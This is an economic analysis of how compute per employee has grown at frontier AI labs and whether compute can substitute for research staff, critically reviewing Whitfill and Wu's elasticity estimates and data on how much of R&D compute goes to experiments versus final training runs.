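The low and high rates use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% range for 2025 and leave the 2024 estimate at its median. Varying both years independently would exaggerate the uncertainty, because some errors raise or lower both figures together. If Epoch AI has overestimated DeepMind's share of Google's chips, for example, it has probably done so in both years.

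Even the low rates are well above 1, so only a large error would make the increase disappear. The levels are much less certain. OpenAI had either slightly more computing power per employee than Anthropic or less than half as much, depending on which headcount is right.

The middle rates for OpenAI are probably too high, because they use growth rates fitted to many years of data and its hiring sped up after ChatGPT. Press and market-research figures roughly agree that OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023. It had 103,000 H100-equivalents, or about 130 per employee. If the press-based estimate of 3,300 employees at the end of 2025 is right, that ratio quadrupled in two years, or doubled every year.

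If the higher headcounts are right and OpenAI had 8,800 employees at the end of 2025, its staff more than tripled each year and its computing power per employee grew only 1.2x a year. Given how accurate the two kinds of source were for Anthropic, a doubling every year is the better estimate, and it is close to Anthropic's 2.1x a year.

Growth in Anthropic's compute per employee may have slowed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, about four times as much as at the end of 2025. With staff growing 2.7x a year, electric power per employee would rise 1.3x to 1.6x. Computing power per employee would rise somewhat faster, because newer chips are more efficient.

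### From employees to researchers

These ratios include people who don't do research and chips that serve customers. At OpenAI, correcting for one of these raises the growth rate and correcting for the other lowers it.

Research took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, a share that Epoch AI puts at roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's spending estimates for 2024 imply that research's share was 74% that year. R&D compute would then have grown from about 284,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of 3.1, compared with 4.5 if the share had stayed the same. OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest that the share fell less, because R&D made up 62% of what the company paid Microsoft in 2025. At that share, R&D compute would have grown by a factor of 3.8.

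Research staff have probably grown more slowly than total staff. In a study of job postings, Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's openings within a year, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. Openings are weak evidence about who already works at a company, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none. But a company whose openings are shifting toward sales is unlikely to be increasing the proportion of researchers on its staff.

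The table below combines the two corrections for OpenAI in 2025, assuming total staff doubled. The last column shows the result if research staff grew by only 1.5x, as they would have if researchers had fallen from 60% to 45% of the workforce.

| Research's share of compute, 2024 to 2025 | Research staff grew 2.0x | Research staff grew 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3x | 3.0x |
| Fell from 74% to 62% | 1.9x | 2.5x |
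| Fell from 74% to 50% | 1.5x | 2.0x |

R&D compute per researcher grew by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0, depending on the case. The simple ratio, all chips divided by all employees, grew by a factor near the middle of that range. Its growth would exactly match that of R&D compute per researcher if research's share of compute fell to half and research staff grew by a factor of about 1.4.

At Anthropic, both corrections probably raise the growth rate. Research and internal use made up a growing share of its compute spending between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its sales team expanded. If both trends held during 2025, compute per researcher grew faster than the 2.1x in the table of employees.

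The evidence on DeepMind's research compute is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in expenses for 2025 under "Alphabet-level activities", most of it for shared AI research. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had on the order of a million H100-equivalents for R&D, or about 140 per employee. OpenAI had about 260 per employee, based on the headcount from press reports.

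### Meta's claim

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised his new lab "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher". He didn't say whom he counted as a researcher, or whether he included the chips used for full-size training runs and for serving users. Epoch AI concluded that the statement was too vague to help it estimate the lab's chips.

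Industry-leading compute is the easier part of Meta's promise to check, and Meta had probably not achieved it by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute was 1.7 times its estimate for Meta's lab, and the top of its range for Meta was below its median for OpenAI. Part of this gap is compute that OpenAI uses to serve its many customers. OpenAI's R&D compute was around 900,000 H100-equivalents, so Meta's lab would have been close behind if it used most of its million for research.

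To match OpenAI's 520 H100-equivalents per employee, Meta's lab could have had at most 1,900 employees sharing those chips. Across Epoch AI's range, that limit runs from 1,200 to 3,100. To have twice OpenAI's ratio, which is a modest reading of "by far", the lab would have needed fewer than 1,000 employees. Heninger's latest count for Meta's AI division was below Anthropic's 2,300, which implies at least 430 H100-equivalents per employee. That would put Meta roughly level with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the count may predate the lab's hiring spree in 2025.

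SpaceXAI is a rival for the title too. With 635,000 H100-equivalents, it would match OpenAI's ratio if it had about 1,200 employees.

Zuckerberg may have had a much smaller group in mind. The lab has a core team, led by Alexandr Wang, that works on frontier language models. If 100 researchers had a tenth of the lab's chips, each would have about 1,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice OpenAI's average. But OpenAI could also single out a favored team, and nobody outside either company knows how much compute such teams get. When employees are counted the same way at each company, the evidence fits a lab near the top of the industry but not far ahead.

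Zuckerberg was also describing a plan, and Meta has kept adding capacity. In 2025 it signed contracts to rent chips that would cost around $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully running, but little of that capacity was available by December. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That is nearly four times what the lab had in 2025, though the lab may have to share Hyperion with Meta's recommendation systems.

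### Why computing power has outgrown spending

Computing power per employee has grown faster than compute spending per employee at both companies with usable figures. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute spending growth at 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. The table compares this with the growth of chips and staff. The periods don't match exactly, because Anthropic's spending growth runs to the third quarter of 2026, while the chip estimates end in December 2025.

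| Growth per year | OpenAI, from 2023 | Anthropic, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 3x | 4x |
| H100-equivalents | 4.1x | 5.7x |
| Staff | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| Spending per employee | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| H100-equivalents per employee | 2.0x | 2.1x |

At both companies, computing power per employee grew about 1.4 times as fast as spending per employee. Better chips are the obvious explanation. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys in new AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. It hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. A lab that rents chips on multi-year contracts benefits only on the capacity it adds, but 78% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

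OpenAI's figures for 2025 allow a rough check. Its cloud spending rose 2.4x, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Multiplying by 1.49 to account for better price-performance gives 3.6x growth in computing power, between the 3.2x implied by Epoch AI's spending method and the 4.5x from its power method. Growth of 4.5x would require price-performance to have improved by nearly 90% in a year. That could have happened in the year Blackwell arrived, but the power method may instead have underestimated OpenAI's chip total for 2024.

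Computing power doesn't always have to grow faster than spending, though, because rental prices depend on demand as well as chip quality. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is around $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice the usual $2.

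Anthropic's older contracts presumably protected it from most of the 30% price increase. If it had paid 30% more for every hour of computing, the 1.8-fold rise in its spending per employee on R&D compute and internal use would have bought only 1.4 times as much computing power per employee.

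## Statistical estimates of whether compute can replace researchers

Computing power per employee has roughly doubled each year at OpenAI and Anthropic. If compute can replace researchers, companies should buy much more of it per researcher as it gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, therefore requires prices as well as counts of chips and staff. Whitfill and Wu appear to have made the only such estimate for frontier AI companies. Their results, all from the same data, suggest that compute substitutes very well for researchers if it is measured in FLOP, but not at all if it is measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run.

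### Earlier estimates from factories and computer vision

Before that study, anyone who wanted a value for σ had to borrow one from another field. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated it for capital and labor in American manufacturing, and they explain why it is hard to estimate. Suppose machines get cheaper relative to workers and factories install more machines per worker. Easy substitution could explain this, but so could new technology that favors machines. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products can't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires price changes that are unrelated to whether new technology favors machines or workers.

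Oberfield and Raval therefore compared plants in places with different wages. Unusually productive local factories can raise wages, so Oberfield and Raval also isolated the wage differences caused by outside influences, such as a climate that attracts workers. They found a σ of about 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The sector's σ is higher because a rise in wages also shifts sales toward plants that use less labor. Their earlier estimate for the sector, from 2014, was about 0.7. They also list other economists' estimates, some for whole economies, which range from about 0.5 to 1.6.

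These values are weak evidence about AI labs because experiments yield information, while machine tools make products. But the gap between plant and sector values may also exist between individual labs and the AI industry. If cheaper compute helps the most compute-heavy labs grow faster than the others, σ for the industry will be higher than σ for any one lab.

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied published research on computer vision. They collected the accuracy and training compute of 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that labeled images or located objects in them. To measure what the scientists contributed, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network summarized the track record of each paper's authors as a single number, which it used to predict the paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference.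 The researchers then estimated how much a model's improvement over the baselines of its day depended on this number and on compute.

With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. If σ is 1, compute's share of a cost-minimizing research budget equals its effect divided by the sum of the two effects. That share was between 29% and 44%, depending on the task and the version of the model. In most American science and engineering fields, capital's share is below 20%.

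Besiroglu and colleagues also tested the assumption that σ is 1. They added a term for the squared gap between log human capital and log compute, which should have no effect if σ is exactly 1. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

However, their compute figure covers only the training of the model that a paper presents, not the experiments behind it. A team that trains a larger version of an old design gets a better score, which the method counts as new knowledge. The estimate therefore partly measures how well scale can substitute for new ideas in making a model more accurate, which is different from how well experiments can substitute for thought in the search for better algorithms.

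Compute's share is much larger at today's labs than the earlier 29–44%. It was about 64% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 72% and 75%, respectively, of spending on R&D compute and staff. A σ above 1 would explain the rise, since compute became far cheaper in the meantime. But these budgets also cover full-scale training runs, and a lab that builds language models may need more compute than a vision researcher, whatever the price.

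### The estimating equation

Whitfill and Wu start from a company that wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost. It pays w for a year of a worker's labor and r for a unit of compute, so its bill is wL + rK. At the lowest cost, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on labor. If it didn't, the company could save money by shifting its spending from one to the other. With the CES function, this condition is:

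(γ/(1−γ)) × (L/K)^(1/σ) = r/w

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

The log of compute per worker thus equals a constant plus σ times the log of the ratio of the wage to the price of compute. Plotting the first log against the second gives a line with slope σ.

This raw-compute model assumes that a researcher's need for compute doesn't depend on the size of frontier models. The alternative replaces K with the number of frontier-scale experiments, E = xK/T, where T is the compute of the final training run and x is the factor for extrapolating from small experiments. Each experiment then costs rT/x, and the same steps lead to:

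ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T

In practice, the frontier-experiment model adds one variable, the log of training compute.

### The data and the results

The panel covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. These years add up to 25 observations, but the results table reports 27. Whitfill and Wu assembled five variables:

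- Staff: total headcount from PitchBook.
- Training compute: the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the models a company released in a year. If it released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- Experiment compute: one third of training compute, for every company and year.
- Wages: average staff costs from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They filled the other years from job postings, news reports and salary websites.
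- Price of compute: rental rates for the chips each company probably used, in dollars per FLOP.

Over the period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and compute per employee rose. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant, so the estimates depend only on changes within companies. The table shows their main results and checks, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
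|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A σ of 2.58 means that when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 2.6% more compute per worker. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

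The standard errors in parentheses are probably too small, because the method behind them works well only with many companies. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data, which raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier-scale experiments. The 95% confidence intervals are then 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, neither of which includes 1.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. That description fits the frontier-experiment estimates, which all stay far below 1, but it fits the others less well. Changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the raw-compute σ from 2.58 to 0.89. A σ of 0.89 would make compute and labor weak complements, but the estimate does not differ reliably from 1. The estimate for 2020 onward, the period most relevant to large language models, is less than one standard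 error above 1.

### Why the two models disagree

Multiplying both sides of the condition for K/L by r/w turns it into a statement about spending:

rK/(wL) = constant × (w/r)^(σ−1)

The left side is the amount a company spends on experiment compute per dollar of pay. This ratio is the same whether one counts FLOP or experiments, because both describe the same purchases. The ratio rose in Whitfill and Wu's data, so compute took a growing share of the research budget.

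As in the example of the invented company, the two models differ only in the price they use. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, so growing spending on compute implies a σ above 1. Training runs grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell, so a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, and the same growth in spending implies a σ below 1.

As long as FLOP get cheaper relative to pay and frontier-scale experiments get more expensive, any comparison of two dates will therefore put σ above 1 by one measure and below 1 by the other, unless shares of spending stay constant, in which case both measures give exactly 1. Better data on the same companies could change the size of the two estimates, or even switch which one is above 1, but would not make them agree.

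### The missing data on experiments

Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute, so they took the ratio of one third from a report by The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this ratio their coarsest variable.

In the raw-compute model, a constant error in this ratio doesn't affect the slope. If the true amount of experiment compute was c times their figure, the left side of the equation becomes ln(cK/L) = ln c + ln(K/L), and the extra ln c becomes part of the constant. Each company has its own constant, so c can differ between companies. The slope changes only if the ratio drifted over time.

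In the frontier-experiment model, the assumption does much more. If K = T/3, the number of frontier-scale experiments is E = xK/T = x/3, the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. Substituting T/3 for K and subtracting ln T from both sides shows what remains of the equation:

−ln L = constant + σ ln(w/r) − σ ln T

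The equation no longer includes experiments and now describes only headcount. A σ of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had slightly more staff when compute was cheap relative to wages. The model explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for raw compute, but much of this fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the original equation.

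The estimate also conflicts with the model behind it. With σ at −0.10, the equation implies that headcount should have shrunk slightly as training runs grew, but Heninger estimates that headcount grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 a year at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. This conflict can arise because Whitfill and Wu took σ from the coefficient on prices alone, without requiring the coefficient on training compute to equal 1 − σ.

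Growth rates alone give a rough estimate that is consistent with the model. Suppose that each year a lab's staff doubles, its final training run grows fivefold, and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 relative to pay. The table shows the σ each model would give, depending on how experiment compute changed relative to the final run.

| Experiment compute relative to the final run, each year | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
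|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Stays constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Grows 1.5x | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Doubles | 4.8 | 0 |

With a constant ratio, these rates give an estimate close to the published 2.58 for raw compute. For frontier-scale experiments, they give 0.5. Experiments and labor would still be complements at that value, but a lab could benefit somewhat from extra researchers without running more experiments.

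Later evidence shows that the ratio of one third is far too low. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026; the same Cheryl Wu) put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The other 90.4% was 9.4 times the spending on final runs, and that multiple is 28 times the assumed ratio. Other R&D compute spending was 3.4 times final-run spending at MiniMax and 7.1 times at Z.ai. The gap would be somewhat smaller in FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

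Part of the error arises because Whitfill and Wu applied the reported ratio to published models, taking a third of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million, so most of the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly classed as training must have paid for something else. Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main release of 2024, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that would have cost about $37 million at $2 per chip-hour, if the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed. OpenAI's separate research category was $1 billion or more, at least 27 times as much.

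These errors don't matter if they were equally large every year, and there is too little evidence to tell whether they were. But the change over time would have to be very large to reverse the findings. At the growth rates in the table, the frontier-experiment σ would rise above 1 only if experiment compute had roughly halved each year relative to the final run. OpenAI's experiments used 9.4 times as much compute as its final runs in 2024, so at that rate they would have used about 2,400 times as much in 2016.

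The ratio has probably risen more recently. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at least doubled in 2025, while GPT-5, released that year, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. A rising ratio widens the gap between the two estimates.

The constant ratio also undermines an argument that Whitfill and Wu make against the raw-compute model. They argue that if the model were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change the coefficient on prices, yet it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But because their experiment compute is training compute divided by three, adding training compute means explaining compute per worker with its own numerator. That would change the coefficient even if the raw-compute model were correct.

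### Staff, wages and prices

Using total headcount doesn't bias the estimates if researchers stayed a constant share of each company's staff. But their share probably fell as OpenAI and Anthropic built sales and support teams. If so, compute per researcher grew faster than compute per employee, and the raw-compute σ should be higher. The frontier-experiment σ should be lower, because with a constant number of experiments it depends on how fast staff grew. Correcting the headcount would widen the gap between the two estimates.

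Wages are a greater weakness. Only about half of the observations use wages from financial statements, mostly DeepMind's. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu looked up salaries for mid-level research scientists and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. But employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in stock, which has risen sharply in value. If salary fell from 40% to 20% of total pay over eight years in which compute got cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year relative to measured wages, total pay would have risen twice as much as the data show, and the raw-compute σ would fall from 2.58 to about 2.1. Over such a long period, the fall in compute prices outweighs even a large error in pay. The DeepMind-only estimate, which uses the best wage data, supports this with a σ of 2.3.

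The compute prices are uncertain too, because Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used each year. They used market rental rates even for companies that own many of their chips or get them through partnerships with cloud providers.

Even perfect price data would leave the problem that Oberfield and Raval faced. Whitfill and Wu give an example: if researchers became more productive in general, both their wages and the amount of compute they can use well could rise. Compute per worker would then rise along with wages even if neither input could replace the other. To guard against this, Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using only the part of the wage-to-compute price ratio that they could predict from general wages for skilled workers in each company's area. This assumes that an AI company's methods don't affect what local accountants or engineers earn.

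The results barely changed, but this check is weaker than it looks. The price ratio changed mostly because chips got cheaper, which wages in San Francisco or London don't affect. Local wages probably predict the ratio well because both rose over the decade. Investors' enthusiasm for AI and demand for AI products also rose, giving companies reasons to buy compute that were unrelated to its price. In the frontier-experiment model, local wages are also a weak predictor by the usual statistical standard.

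Better algorithms create a similar problem. If they let each FLOP do more useful research, a FLOP is worth more to a company than its rental price suggests. If B is the amount of useful research per FLOP, the raw-compute equation gains a term, (σ−1) ln B, that Whitfill and Wu's main estimate leaves out. If B doubled each year while compute got cheaper by a factor of 1.4, an estimated σ of 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of about 1.5. Omitting the term pushes the estimate further from 1, whether the true σ is above or below 1, but doesn't make complements look like substitutes.

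The equation also assumes that companies can adjust their compute and staff freely each year, but Anthropic faces long lead times and capacity shortages. Whitfill and Wu list most of these limitations themselves, including the small sample and the assumption that all labor is of equal quality.

### What researcher pay has done since 2025

Until recently, changes in researchers' pay hardly affected the ratio of wages to compute prices, because chips improved much faster than pay rose. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. That premium has grown fivefold since 2001, or about 8% a year if the growth took 20 years. By comparison, computing power per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year.

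Competition for researchers became much fiercer in 2025, and Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million to people at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of $1 million a year for most researchers at frontier labs and over $30 million for the stars. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, so they don't cover this period.

A large rise in pay would reverse both of their findings. The table is for a year in which R&D compute per researcher doubles, computing power per dollar improves by 49%, and the final training run grows fivefold. The doubling is within the range calculated above for OpenAI in 2025.

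| Growth in pay per researcher | Growth in compute spending per dollar of pay | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3x | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.3x | 1.0x | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2x | 0.7x | 0.6 | 1.8 |

If pay stays flat, compute's share of the budget rises, and the results resemble Whitfill and Wu's. If pay doubles, labs are spending a growing share on people even though people have become more expensive relative to FLOP, which suggests that FLOP can't easily replace them. If compute is measured in frontier-scale experiments instead, it has become more expensive relative to people, and the same shift in spending is what we would expect if people could replace experiments.

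No reliable figure exists for the growth in typical pay since 2024. OpenAI's accounts don't help, because compute's share of its R&D spending could have risen or fallen in 2025. Still, the raw-compute σ of 2.58 is hard to reconcile with recent events. At that value, if compute per researcher doubled and computing power per dollar improved by 49% in a year, pay would have to have fallen by about 12%.

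The offers in the news are a poor guide to typical pay. If a lab with 1,000 researchers earning $1 million each hires 20 more at $30 million each, average pay rises 57% to $1.57 million, even though hiring another ordinary researcher still costs $1 million. Total pay for these top researchers is also small compared with the cost of chips. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025. Employing 100 researchers at $30 million each would cost $3 billion a year, less than 1% of that amount.

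Epoch AI explains the pay gap of 30 to 1 by the "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay, so the gap doesn't mean that a star researcher does the work of 30 colleagues. The effect occurs when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. In Epoch AI's example, a lab has room for ten large experiments. A star gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much because they would find the same two insights. Stars may also be paid for managing teams or for knowing the results of expensive experiments at rival labs.

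When experiments are scarce, as in the example, a shortage of compute raises the pay of people who choose experiments well. The example also violates the assumption that all labor is alike. Researchers with good judgment can make up for some missing experiments in a way that adding more researchers can't, and a single σ for "labor" averages over both.

Pay may also be high because compute per researcher is high. Anthropic had an estimated $3.7 million a year of compute per employee in early 2026. A researcher who made that much compute 27% more productive would be worth $1 million a year to the company. If compute per researcher doubled, a 14% improvement would be worth as much. If compute per researcher affects wages, an equation that treats wages only as a cause of compute per researcher can't recover σ unless pay or prices also vary for some independent reason.

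### Data that labs could disclose

No independent replication of Whitfill and Wu's study seems to have appeared, and later work has mostly focused on the possibility that compute and labor are complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the study for the idea that experiments "could be a strong complement to research labor", but doesn't mention the estimate of 2.58. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more careful, calling the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and treating the pessimistic result as holding only if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

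Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for AI systems that do research. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies already have these figures. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, count this division of spending among the biggest unknowns.

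Annual figures for experiment compute and research staff would replace the constant ratio of one third and the total headcounts. They would not separate cause from effect, since a lab's budget and pay would still respond to the same boom. Whitfill and Wu plan to address this with randomized trials. For example, a lab could give some randomly chosen teams more compute and others more staff, then compare how much each group improved its algorithms. This would directly measure the effect of an extra chip or colleague, but a team's results over a few months might not show what would happen if a whole company had ten times as many researchers.

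## How many experiments the compute pays for

Twice as much compute lets a researcher run twice as many experiments only if the experiments stay the same size. Suppose a lab's experiment compute grows fourfold in one year, its final training run grows fivefold and its research staff doubles. Compute per researcher doubles (4 ÷ 2). But the lab can run only 80% as many frontier-scale experiments as before (4 ÷ 5), and each researcher can run only 40% as many (0.8 ÷ 2).

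If a researcher's annual compute budget would cover 1% of a final run at the start, it would cover 0.4% of one a year later and 0.06% after three years, even though it would have grown eightfold by then. To keep the number of experiments per researcher constant, the lab would have to increase its experiment compute tenfold every year. Otherwise, its researchers would have to learn as much from experiments that shrink by a factor of 2.5 a year relative to the final run.

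Other assumptions make the decline steeper. In a rough calibration of their model of AI progress, Cunningham and colleagues assume that experiment compute and research staff both triple each year, so compute per researcher stays constant. If compute for final runs still grows fivefold a year, frontier-scale experiments per researcher fall to a fifth of the previous year's number.

The way we count experiments also affects how we interpret the field's history. In a comment exchange on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant argued against a strict compute bottleneck by pointing out that research compute had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Another replied that people who believe in the bottleneck think near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, and that the number of those experiments hadn't risen. Growth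 rates fit the reply, since a ten-million-fold increase over twelve years is 3.8x a year, slightly slower than the 4x to 5x a year that Cunningham and colleagues report for training runs since 2010.

### A smaller final run in 2025

But final training runs don't always grow. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute roughly doubled.

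The explanation is how developers divided the compute for the final run. Until late 2024, they typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, as on post-training, which refines its behavior and skills. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance under the new methods with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

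OpenAI's R&D compute grew by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8 in 2025, according to the estimates above that allow for a falling research share. If the staff doubled and the final run stayed the same size, OpenAI could run 1.5 to 1.9 times as many experiments of that size per employee as the year before. If the final run instead grew fivefold, OpenAI could run only 0.3 to 0.4 times as many experiments of the new size per employee.

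Even so, Epoch AI thinks a shortage of experiment compute helped keep GPT-5 small. Post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required a lot of testing, and each test takes more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and probably had too little of both. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this inference, but it is plausible. It would mean that a lab can have more full-size experiments per researcher and still want more. The size of the final run depends partly on how much compute the lab has for experiments, so a small final run doesn't prove that experiments are plentiful.

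GPT-5 also fits a longer trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, so growth was at most 1.6x a year. The fivefold annual growth applies to the largest runs, which didn't always produce the best models. If the compute per experiment only has to grow as fast as the best models' training compute, the lab in the opening example could run at least 1.3 times as many experiments per researcher each year as the year before.

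Epoch AI expected the pause to be short because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the final run. It predicted that GPT-6, which OpenAI began to release a year later, would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### What remains after the final run

The number of full-size experiments a lab can afford depends on how much of its R&D compute the final runs leave over. Denain and Wu estimated this for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. For the two Chinese companies, they took spending on R&D compute from the listing documents and compared it with the cost of training the models each company released about three months later, since most of the spending on a model comes before its release. They calculated the cost of each final run as follows:

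cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share | Other R&D compute ÷ final runs, in dollars | The same in FLOP, if other work has half the utilization |
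|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Denain and Wu measured spending, not computation, and experiments lose more chip time than final runs to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. The last column's assumption that experiments get half the utilization of final runs is only an illustration.

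The shares are rough estimates. Denain and Wu simulated 50,000 combinations of utilization, mostly between 15% and 35% for pre-training, and rental price, mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. In each simulation they applied the same values to all models, so the errors don't average out. Those two ranges alone make a company's final-run cost uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, at 90% confidence. This agrees with the range they report for MiniMax without its Hailuo video models, 6.4% to 23.5% with a median of 12.2%. The same factor would put Z.ai between about 6% and 25%, and MiniMax as a whole between 11% and 45%. MiniMax's range should be wider, because one Hailuo model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its R&D figure leaves out hardware it owns.

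So final runs very probably took less than half of R&D compute at all three companies, but the differences between the companies are less certain. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

If OpenAI had 2,000 employees at the end of 2024, as press reports suggest, around 210 of them would have had to pool their shares of the other R&D compute to repeat that year's final runs once. This calculation overstates the compute available for experiments, because OpenAI also used some of it to produce synthetic training data and models it never released.

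Records from two nonprofit or open-science labs are more detailed. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Excluding synthetic data generation, experiments, failed runs and other development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%, which is 4.6 hours of development for each hour of final training.

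For the institute's earlier models, Morrison and colleagues put the development share at about 50%, or one hour of development for each hour of final training. They attribute the rise to added stages of training, each of which needs its own experiments. Pre-training had the lowest development share, 68.5%, and every post-training stage was above 91%. At this lab, experiment compute clearly grew faster than final-run compute, the opposite of the opening example. This also contradicts the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu's estimates depend on. However, some of the extra compute went to new questions, so researchers didn't necessarily get more experiments per question.

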